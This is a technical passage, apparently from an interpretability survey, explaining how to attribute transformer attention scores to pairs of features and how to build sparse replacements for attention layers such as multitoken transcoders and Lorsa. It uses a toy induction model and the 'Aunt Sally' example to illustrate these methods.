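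The main difficulty is that the graph alone doesn't show whether attention was the crucial step. The induction graph for D A B C A is small and exact and has no error nodes, but it leaves out the mechanism. To explain where a head attends, Ameisen and colleagues propose dividing its attention score among pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. If about a hundred features are active at each position, each head has around 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

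## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Dividing an attention score among pairs of features makes K-composition visible again, because it assigns part of the score to information that acts only through the keys. Kamath and colleagues call this division a QK attribution. They combine it with attribution graphs to find which heads carried an edge in the graph and why those heads attended where they did.

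### Writing a score as a sum over pairs

Suppose we have a sparse dictionary for the residual stream that a head reads. Many dictionaries add a constant vector $b$, the bias, to every reconstruction. The vector at position $i$ is then

$$x_i = \sum_a f_{i,a}\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_{i,a}$ is the activation of feature $a$, $d_a$ is its direction and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error. If we write both vectors in the score $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ this way and multiply out, we get

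$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_{i,a} f_{j,c}\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \sum_a f_{i,a}\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \sum_c f_{j,c}\; b^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; b^{\top} W_{QK}\, b \;+\; E_{ij}$$

The first sum is over all pairs of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, and $E_{ij}$ is the sum of all terms that contain an error. The number $d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, while the activations vary from prompt to prompt. The formula is exact. Kamath and colleagues list its terms by size. Bushnaq and colleagues also split scores into pairwise terms, but they use pairs of weight subcomponents instead of pairs of features.

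GPT-2 adds constants to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, append a 1 to every residual vector and store the constants in an extra row and column of $W_{QK}$, so the score can still be written as a product of two residual vectors and $W_{QK}$.

The terms with $b$ on the key side don't affect where the head attends (apart from the effect of normalisation), because they add the same amount to the score at every key position, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The terms with $b$ on the query side describe the head's general tendency to attend to certain features whatever the current token is.

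### One pair for D A B C A

In the D A B C A model, the eight-feature dictionary has no bias and no error. Two features are active at the last A and two at B's position, so the score of 8 splits into four parts:

| Feature at the last A | "the current token is B" | "the previous token was A" |
|---|---|---|
| "the current token is A" | 0 | 8 |
| "the previous token was C" | 0 | 0 |

One pair carries the whole score. All 16 pairs at the other four positions contribute zero.

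The pairs of features, unlike the attribution graph, distinguish head 2 from a head that always attends two positions back, because that head's score would come from its position signal, not from any pair. They would also distinguish it from a head that matched A with B, or one with −8 in place of 8. Head 1 attends one position back whatever the tokens are, so every pair contributes zero. The analysis cannot explain this attention because its cause is not in the dictionary.

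Reconstruction errors on both the query and key sides affect how much of the score can be attributed to pairs of features. If the sparsity penalty shrinks every activation from 1 to 0.8, the matching pair contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.12, and the other 2.88 falls in the error terms. An error of 4% in the squared length of each vector thus leaves 36% of the score unattributed to any pair of features.

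Ge and colleagues found nearly the same pair in GPT-2 small. In their "WebM" example, they split the induction head's attention score from the second "Web" to the first "M" into contributions from pairs of features. The pairs that contributed most had a "Web" feature on the query side and a "previous token was Web" feature on the key side.

They also describe tracing the output back with attention frozen, then picking an important attention score, splitting it into pairs of features, and tracing the key-side feature back. One can repeat the procedure on the attention of the head that wrote this feature, so each additional layer of K-composition takes one more round.

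### From an edge to the heads that carried it

To use QK attributions, we need to know which heads to examine. An edge in an attribution graph can combine many heads, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* gives an example from GPT-2 in which it takes more than forty heads to account for 80% of a single edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute a head loading, the share of an edge that each head carried. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

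$$a_s\, a_t \left( d_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s \right) A^{h}_{ij}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations. In the D A B C A model, the edge from "the current token is A" at position 2 to "the previous token was A" at position 3 has one loading of 1, from head 1. If two identical heads each wrote half of the record, each would have a loading of 0.5.

This formula works only when the two features are one layer apart. Over longer distances, the number of paths between them grows exponentially, because each attention layer adds another choice of head and position. In a model with twelve heads per layer, two features that are ten tokens and five attention layers apart have about 280 million paths between them, compared with twelve for features one layer apart. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, because they replace only the MLP layers.

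Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to limit every path to a single head. The first was to replace each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, with its own features for moving information between positions. The second was to train a dictionary on the output of each attention layer and add its features to the graph as intermediate nodes. The third was to train a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. They chose the third because the other two let errors build up from layer to layer.

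This choice leaves the original nonlinear MLP between two dictionaries, so the edges through it are derivatives taken on one prompt. Suppose a neuron has an input of −0.5 and outputs zero for any negative input. Its derivative is zero, so a feature that would raise the input by 1 appears to have no effect, even though it would raise the output to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or specific to the prompt.

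*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures a related problem in small Pythia models with top-k dictionaries on neighbouring layers. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph misses these changes because it keeps the original selection fixed. On one pair of layers, the graph's median error in predicting the new activations was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

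Choosing the top features again after adding the predicted changes cut the error to 0.121. But when Li wrote the corrected activations back into the model, they predicted its output less accurately than the standard activations did. The problem also depends on the type of dictionary. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, the features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the squared change, compared with at least 73% in the top-k pairs.

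### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The original attribution graph showed only that the model had copied "Sally". So Kamath and colleagues set out to explain why the model attended to "Sally" from the second "Aunt", and how information about "Aunt" had reached the first "Sally".

To explain the attention to "Sally", they traced the inputs of the "Sally" logit and of "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt". The edges from the earlier "Sally" ran through a small set of heads. The QK attributions of these heads suggested two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. The second search relied on "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side, at "Sally".

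They tested this by scaling those features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention. The values the heads copied stayed the same, so the experiment could affect the answer only by changing where the heads attended. Removing the features completely stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

They had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that other heads compensate, so that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many, which supports this explanation. They left a closer study of the compensation for later. If it is common, ablating a single induction head in a large model will understate how much the model relies on induction.

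A few heads carried the information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally" by writing the "last token was Aunt" feature there. Their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, "title preceding name" features, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

The new graph recovers both halves of the mechanism, but the evidence is stronger for the later half. The intervention acted directly on the features that the later heads read. It didn't interrupt the earlier heads, so only the graph supports the claim that they supply this information. The two sets of features also have different labels, "last token was Aunt" and "name of aunt/uncle", and the model may need further steps to turn one into the other.

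It is also unclear why the earlier heads attend one position back. A first name would match a title much earlier in the text just as well. Kamath and colleagues say they ignored position here and that it probably matters when a text contains several names with titles. The pairs may therefore describe only part of what these heads do.

### Two matches in one head

One pair of features is usually not enough to explain an attention score. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the query side interact separately with "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

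We can arrange these contributions in a two-by-two table, with the query features as rows and the key features as columns. The diagonal entries are large and the other two are close to zero. In a rank-one table, the rows are multiples of each other, so two large diagonal entries would require the other two to be large as well. The interaction therefore has a rank of at least two. In the D A B C A model, the corresponding table for all four tokens is 8 times the identity matrix, which has a rank of four.

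Independent matches add to the attention score, and softmax exponentiates that score, so their effects on attention multiply. If each match added 4 to the score, a token that satisfied both would get $e^4 \approx 55$ times the attention of a token that satisfied only one. A head can therefore combine a literal match with a looser one and strongly favour tokens that meet both conditions.

Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification". The query-side bias also interacted with general name features, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. A similar tendency appeared in the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The heads that picked out option B responded to "correct answer" features on the key side, partly through the query-side bias and more strongly when the context called for an answer. This accounts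 for a step missing from the original graph. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Matching sounds and places

Luger and colleagues built QK attributions into HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows what a head attends to across a large set of texts. In a poem, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared earlier, so the head can't be matching identical tokens.

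The largest contribution to this score came from a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In a literal induction head, we would expect "the current token is X" on the query side and "token after X" on the key side. This pair has the same structure with a sound in place of X, so the QK circuit matches loosely. The head still copies literally, reading "the current token is a line break" and promoting a line break.

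Another head provides a traced example of K-composition outside induction. It tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. In a text about a trip to Zambia, though, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "a real laugh", a phrase unrelated to places.

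The feature pair that contributed most to this score was "Ivory Coast" in the query and "Zambian" in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian features at "a". The attention pattern alone would have suggested that the later head was responding to the word "a" itself.

When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This supports the claim that the head compares the two places, although something besides the mismatch evidently affects the attention too. As in the "Aunt Sally" study, the experiment changed what the later head compared but did not change the earlier head's output.

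### Splitting a score without a dictionary

The feature labels in all these examples come from a dictionary, which may miss or split the features a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work directly with queries and keys. They choose a property in advance and collect two sets of keys for each query, one that matches the query on that property and one that doesn't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

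$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which matching queries and keys agree, and the number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

For head 2 in the D A B C A model, let the property be "the key's previous token is the query's current token". If all combinations are equally common and we divide the factor of 8 evenly between queries and keys, the average for matches is $2I$, and the average for mismatches has 0 on the diagonal and 2/3 everywhere else. The difference has three singular values of 8/3 and one of zero, so its rank is three, although head 2's QK circuit has rank four. The missing direction adds the same amount to the score of every position,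 which doesn't change the softmax output, so the three recovered directions are exactly the part of the match that affects attention.

Lee and colleagues first tested their method on small attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both properties when the head had room for them. Otherwise, the head stored them in superposition and the estimates were wrong. Exchanging the two properties between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other.

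One experiment used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask Llama 3.1-8B where one of them is. Some heads find the right box using both the object's position in the list, which takes two or three dimensions, and its identity, which takes nine or ten. Swapping both moved most of the attention to another box, but part of the attention score remained unexplained.

The method's main limitation is that researchers must already know what to look for. A researcher who suspected that a head matches the current token against a record of the previous one could use the method to confirm this and measure its rank. Someone who had never heard of induction heads would be unlikely to choose that property to test. Lee and colleagues did not test induction heads.

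Another approach splits the score among the model components that wrote to the residual stream. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) do this in *Every Component is a Lookup* with a method called UNPACK, which runs the model once, without interventions or additional training, and traces credit backward through keys, queries and values separately. It measures a component's influence on a head's attention by holding the query fixed and taking the standard deviation of the component's contributions to the score across all key positions. In the D A B C A model, head 1 contributes 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, so the standard deviation is 3.2. If it contributed 8 everywhere, the standard deviation would be zero, which is correct because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention.

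UNPACK was tested on GPT-2 small with 100 sentences of the "John and Mary" type. The test started from four known induction heads and ranked earlier heads by their influence on the keys. A previous-token head was among the stored results in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. Heads that detect repeated names had the strongest influence on the queries.

This is useful evidence for K-composition in a trained model, and UNPACK labels the link as one through keys. But UNPACK identifies a head, not the information the head wrote. The number of paths still grows quickly with depth, so UNPACK drops weak ones to keep the calculation manageable. Early components can also accumulate high totals simply because many paths lead to them. Chen and colleagues could recover the expected structure by looking at keys, queries or values alone, but they had to know which of the three to examine.

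### Competition between positions

A list of feature pairs explains the attention score before softmax, but the model uses the attention weight after softmax. The match in D A B C A contributes 8 to B's score whether there are four other positions or 2,047, although B gets much less attention in the longer text. A large term can also be irrelevant. A pair that added 50 to the score at every position would come first in the list for B but have no effect on attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* makes a similar point and adds measures based on the weights after softmax.

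Kamath and colleagues can compute the feature pairs, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the terms that kept attention away from the alternatives. Luger and colleagues note that a head could implement "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A higher scores than B. Examining one pair of positions at a time would never reveal this rule.

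In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) attribute the attention weight itself to signals from earlier components. They use the singular value decomposition to split $W_{QK}$ into rank-one parts, and treat each combination of an earlier component and one of these parts as a candidate signal. They rank the candidates with integrated gradients, which average the derivative of the weight as the signals grow from zero to full strength. Then they remove candidates, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold.

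The averaging matters because softmax is almost flat near its maximum. For the record of A, the derivative at full strength gives only about 0.01, whereas integrated gradients give 0.80, which is how much the attention on B falls when the record is removed.

It is still hard to say what a signal means. All the singular values of head 2's QK circuit are 8, so its decomposition isn't unique. If the singular directions line up with the tokens, one direction accounts for the whole score of 8. With another equally valid choice, four directions contribute 2 each and none corresponds to a token. Exact ties like this are unlikely in trained models, but singular directions still need not correspond to features. Franco and colleagues automatically generated descriptions of the signals, which fit better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

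### Position and rules that hold beyond one prompt

Rotary attention rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score then becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. We can still split this score into pairs of features, but the same pair contributes a different amount at every distance. The distance isn't a feature in the residual stream, so it has no entry of its own in the list. Franco and colleagues restore a single $W_{QK}$ for each head by rotating the residual vectors first. That makes the calculation simpler, but the position information is now mixed into the vectors.

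We can sometimes measure how much content and position each matter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that attends to matching opening brackets and rotates only 64 of its 256 query and key coordinates. The head attended most to the correct bracket in 17.57% of test cases, compared with 15.27% using only the unrotated coordinates and 0.041% using only the rotated ones. This head therefore relies mainly on content. We expect position to matter far more for a previous-token head, so a list of feature pairs would omit the main reason for its attention.

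The analysis also covers only one prompt at a time. For D A B C A, it identifies the pair for A but doesn't show that the rule's other pairs exist. The full rule needs four pairs, one for each token, or 50,000 with a realistic vocabulary. If the dictionary has one feature for every combination of a token and its predecessor, the four-token rule needs 64 pairs, because each match can occur with any of the four tokens before the query and any of the four at the key position.

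HeadVis gives an example of how this can mislead. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends between the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, its QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had indicated this limit.

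The weights can sometimes suggest a more general rule. Kamath and colleagues found heads that check whether a statement is right, such as whether "yellow" fits "banana". Some attend when the two agree and others when they conflict. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the heads that respond to agreement and mostly negative for the others, which is evidence of a common rule that doesn't depend on any particular pair of features. The eigenvalues don't show which properties the heads compare or for which inputs the rule fails.

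## Sparse replacements for the attention layer

Feature pairs explain the attention score of one of the model's own heads, but a head may do several jobs at once. Another approach is to train a replacement for the attention layer, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. The replacement has many simple parts, only a few of which are active at any position. For K-composition, it matters most whether the replacement reuses the original attention patterns or learns its own query and key weights.

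The motivation for these replacements is attention superposition, the idea that a layer performs more attention tasks than it has heads. A task is then spread over several heads, which also contribute to other tasks. Anthropic researchers built a toy model that performs five attention tasks with two heads. If language models do the same, the feature pairs that contribute to one head's attention score belong to several tasks and can mislead anyone trying to understand one of them.

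### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe a stand-in called a multitoken transcoder, and ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. It reads the residual stream before an attention layer and predicts the layer's output in three steps:

$$f_{j,m} = \text{ReLU}(e_m \cdot x_j + b_m), \qquad g_{i,m} = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{m,h} A^h_{ij} \Big) f_{j,m}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_m g_{i,m}\, d_m$$

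An encoder computes how active feature $m$ is at each source position $j$. A weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns then moves that activation to position $i$, where a decoder writes the direction $d_m$. Training sets each feature's weights $\lambda_{m,h}$, which are the same on every prompt. The mix can also include a pattern that leaves information where it is, so a feature can behave like part of an MLP.

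In the D A B C A model, a transcoder for layer 1 could have a feature that reads "the current token is A" at position 2, uses head 1's attention pattern to move that information to position 3, and writes "the previous token was A" there. A crosscoder can't represent this step. In layer 2, a second feature reads the B at position 3, moves it to the last position with a weight of 0.9987, and raises the logit of B.

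The first of these features represents what head 1 writes, but neither explains why head 1 looks one position back or why head 2 prefers position 3, because both facts are built into the borrowed attention patterns. The second feature doesn't read the record of A. Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge that multitoken transcoders can't explain, even in principle, how attention patterns form.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and many used nearly identical mixes of heads. We would expect such clusters if one head copies many different tokens, since each feature can move only one direction. But we can't infer from a cluster that its features follow a single rule. If induction used a few broad rules and other behaviours moved one piece of information each, there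 should be a few large clusters and many small ones. Jermyn and colleagues instead found a smooth range of cluster sizes.

Another common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The two contributions cancel when both tokens activate the feature equally, so it may detect changes from one token to the next. This differs from the record of the previous token that an induction head needs, and the researchers weren't sure what such features were for.

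They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They regard this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies a model that relates images to text, nevertheless uses a separate encoder for each head's output to avoid mixing the heads. This design also inherits the attention patterns, because a head's output already reflects where it attended.

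Kamath and colleagues rejected multitoken transcoders for their graphs because errors build up across layers. Each layer's output is only a prediction, and its error stays in the residual stream that later layers take as input.

### Early attempts to learn the pattern

Jermyn and colleagues had begun with a more ambitious design, an attention replacement layer. It has many heads with their own query, key, value and output weights, and learns to reproduce the original layer's output. To keep the heads simple, they add a penalty for each one:

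$$\big( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \; \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and every nonzero singular value is 1. Four unrelated rules, each linking one pair of tokens to one output, have a total penalty of 4 as separate heads but $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$ as a single head. Induction over four tokens also has a penalty of 8 as a single head. Splitting it into four heads that each match one token and can copy any of the four raises the total to $4 \times 4^{0.75} \approx 11.3$. The penalty therefore favors putting unrelated rules in separate heads and keeping induction in one head.

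This is the only design here whose training objective directly favours representing the induction rule once. Jermyn and colleagues found heads that appeared to do induction, but the results were messy and the layer was difficult to train and scale. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

The next method, QK diagonalisation, approximates the attention pattern. It encodes a head's queries and keys as two lists of features and lets the first query feature interact only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on. The sum of these interactions goes through a softmax, and training compares the result with the original pattern. For head 2 in the example, four pairs would be enough, one for each token. Because the comparison comes after the softmax, the method also has to reproduce how the head divides its attention among positions.

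With one direction on each side of a pair, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to match the original attention patterns using few active features. Whatever the total number of features, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some were more general than token matching, such as features for surnames, syllables beginning with C or K, and words about directions. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that one direction per side was too restrictive, and moved on to features with several. In the example, a single feature with four directions per side could represent the whole match. The method still starts from the queries and keys, so finding which earlier head supplied the record takes a further step.

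### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a replacement with thousands of heads per layer, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa. Each head reads one direction $w_v^m$ and writes one direction $w_o^m$:

$$z_i^m = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g(m)}_{ij}\, (w_v^m \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^m\, w_o^m$$

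Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations $z_i^m$ contribute to Lorsa's output at each position. The heads in group $g(m)$ share query and key weights, which Lorsa learns itself and uses to compute the attention pattern $A^{g(m)}$. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original attention layer.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
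| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Each group in Pythia contains 64 Lorsa heads, matching the number of dimensions in an original head's values. A group is therefore almost the same as an ordinary head, except that sparsity applies to each of its 64 outputs. He and colleagues would have preferred smaller query and key vectors, but performance fell sharply when these had fewer dimensions than the originals. They suggest that a single attention task may need several dimensions to decide where to attend, as induction does when it has to recognise many different previous tokens. Their suggestion fits both the D A B C A model, where the match for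 four tokens has rank four, and the trouble that Jermyn and colleagues had with single directions.

For head 2 in the example, Lorsa could use four heads that share one set of query and key weights, with each head copying one of the tokens A, B, C and D. At the last A, the head for B has an activation of 0.9987 and the others are close to zero, so keeping only the largest changes almost nothing. The shared weights encode the match once. If the four heads were in different groups, each group would have to learn the match separately, and the learned versions might differ between tokens.

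### Induction for "you"

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found a Lorsa head in layer 5 that does induction for the word "you". It reads "you" and "your" features and raises the logits of several versions of "you". On the query side, its attention depends mainly on features for the current token. On the key side, it depends on features for the previous token, such as "with", "thank" or "do", and on a feature for the current token being "you". Other heads do induction for "ve", surnames, abbreviations or Italian text.

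The "you" head draws almost equally on two original heads, although their measured effects on induction overall are 4.00 and 0.62. Studying only the strongest original induction head would therefore miss about half of what produces "you". About half of all Lorsa heads in the model correspond mainly to one original head, a quarter to two, and the rest to three or more.

To find out which features control the attention, the researchers removed one feature at a time from either the queries or the keys, recomputed the attention pattern and measured how much it changed. Unlike a list of contributions to the score, this method accounts for competition between positions. But they ranked features by the largest change in a million tokens, so the top features may matter only in unusual cases. Removing features from one side at a time also doesn't show that "thank" in the query pairs with "thank" in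 the key.

There are candidates for the earlier half of the circuit too. One head in layer 4 is labeled "previous token is can/could", and another in layer 11 "previous token is make". The layer 4 head could pass its output to an induction head in layer 5, but the layer 11 head can't pass its output to any induction head because layer 11 is the last layer. He et al. report that their early attempts to find Lorsa heads linked by Q- or K-composition failed, so they had found units in this model that look like both halves of the circuit but had not established a link between them.

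They don't explain how the earlier heads select the previous position. Lorsa applies the original model's rotary position scheme to its queries and keys, so the rule for selecting that position would have to be in how Lorsa's weights interact with the rotation. As with QK attributions, features of the residual stream may not reveal this rule.

In the version presented at ICLR 2026, He and colleagues also report "subtoken induction heads", which work on characters instead of whole tokens. A dictionary with one feature per token could easily hide this kind of rule.

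### How good is the substitute?

He et al. measured how understandable Lorsa's heads are by having GPT-4o describe each one and then use the description to predict the head's activations, or the positions it read from, on other text. They compared Lorsa with sparse autoencoders of the same size in 24 tests across Pythia's twelve layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15. Because the tests only measure whether a description predicts what a Lorsa head does, they don't establish whether the original layer does it for the same reason.

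Reconstruction error doesn't settle that question either. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when its query and key weights started at random, 11.2% when they started from the original weights and could change, and 12.4% when they were fixed at the original weights. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something during training that isn't in the original query and key weights.

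The original patterns, however, already produce the original output exactly, so changing them can help only because the replacement's outputs must be sparse and one-dimensional. The new patterns may separate tasks that the original heads mixed together, as He and colleagues hope, or they may compensate for what the sparse outputs leave out. The fixed weights perform only about one percentage point worse, so they would be a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wanted to know why the original heads attend where they do. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, documentation from the same research group, now strongly recommends starting from the original weights.

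A change to the D A B C A model shows how a replacement could go wrong. Suppose that in the training text, A is always followed by B, and B always follows A. We replace the comparison in head 2 with another rule: from A, give a score of 8 to every earlier B. On D A B C A, the weight on B is still 0.9987, and almost all other predictions after A in the training text would be the same too. (The exceptions are texts that begin with A, because head 1 treats the first token as its own predecessor.)

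But the new rule doesn't use the previous-token record, so the link between the layers is gone. On D B A C A, the original model predicts C and the replacement predicts B. If we erase the record of A in the original text, the original model's attention on B falls to 0.2, while the replacement's stays at 0.9987.

Real text contains many near-fixed pairs, such as "Harry" and "Potter", and the "you" head's attention depends partly on whether a token is "you". The original heads' attention may depend on this too. Jermyn and colleagues found some evidence that where information moves is linked to what information moves in language models, unlike in the D A B C A model. Finding out which explanation is right for "you" would require changing the previous-token features in both the original layer and the replacement and comparing the effects on attention.

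*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* retrains the model to make its own attention sparse, instead of using a replacement layer. In one case, this reduced the number of heads needed to account for 80% of an edge from more than forty to five. An explanation of these heads applies directly to the retrained model, but the original model may have used different heads.

### Complete replacement models

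Researchers can replace every layer of a transformer with sparse parts by using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLP layers. He et al. first did this with a two-layer model. They multiplied features through Lorsa's QK circuits to find the pairs behind each attention score, traced the outputs through the active heads, and obtained a clear graph of an induction circuit. None of the graphs they found involved transcoder features, and they attribute this to the model's limited abilities. Researchers already knew what to expect in a model this small, and the same paper reports no success in finding K-composition in larger ones.

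The group introduced a larger version, called complete replacement models, in February 2026, according to the news list of OpenMOSS's software library, *Llamascopium*. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that generates the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model. Lorsa heads appear as nodes next to transcoder features. For each head, the tool lists the features that contributed most to its attention, both singly and as pairs of a query feature and a key feature. A "previous token" feature that acts only through keys could therefore appear in that list, whereas a graph with frozen attention has no edge for it.

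*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that attributions through MLP transcoders describe the original model only as far as the transcoder approximates it. The formula it reviews for these attributions sets no limit on how far the transcoder's errors could distort them. Lorsa has the same limitation, with the added risk that a small error in an attention score can shift attention to other positions.

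*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets two standards for replacements of MLP layers. The replacement should explain the behaviour on its own, and changing it should have the same effect as changing the original. For induction, the second standard would mean that erasing the previous-token record changes the attention by the same amount in both models. Lin and colleagues illustrate their tool with the Dallas and Austin prompt, on which graphs with frozen attention already worked well. An induction prompt such as "Aunt Sally" would better test what the added attention nodes contribute.

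## Splitting weight matrices into rank-one parts, tested on a toy induction model

A trained replacement for an attention layer can reproduce the layer's output with a different rule, because its training doesn't tie its weights to the original ones. Parameter decomposition does, by requiring its parts to add up to the original weights. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied one version to a small transformer trained on an induction task. They found the expected parts in both layers, but the task probably requires the model to match only one particular token.

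### How stochastic parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split every weight matrix $W^l$ of a network into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u^l_c\, v_c^{l\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $v$ and writes the direction $u$. The method looks for a sum in which the network needs few subcomponents on any one input. (An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, had the same aim but used far more memory, because each of its parts was as large as the whole network.)

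The causal importance $g_c(x)$ of a subcomponent is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far we can remove it on input $x$ without changing the output. If it is 0.95, we can remove up to 5%. If it is 0, we can remove any amount, and we can do so whatever we remove of the other unimportant subcomponents. The method tests this by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)$$

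The mask can fall anywhere between the causal importance and 1.

In the D A B C A model, one subcomponent of head 2's key matrix detects "the previous token was A". Multiplying it by $m$ changes the score of B from 8 to $8m$. The attention on B is 0.9987 for $m = 1$, 0.93 for $m = 0.5$ and 0.2 for $m = 0$. The subcomponent is clearly important at B's position, but its causal importance there could settle somewhat below 1, because the softmax output barely changes when $m$ is slightly reduced. At positions where the previous token was not A, the subcomponent has no effect and its causal importance is 0.

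Testing every combination of removals would take too long, so a small neural network for each subcomponent learns to predict that subcomponent's causal importance. In the original version, the network's only input is the subcomponent's inner activation, $v_c \cdot a$, where $a$ is the vector that the matrix multiplies.

Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, of which the three main ones are

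$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_l \Big\lVert W^l - \sum_c u^l_c\, v_c^{l\top} \Big\rVert_F^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} D\Big( f\big(x \mid W'(x, r^{(s)})\big),\; f(x \mid W) \Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = \sum_l \sum_c \big| g^l_c(x) \big|^p$$

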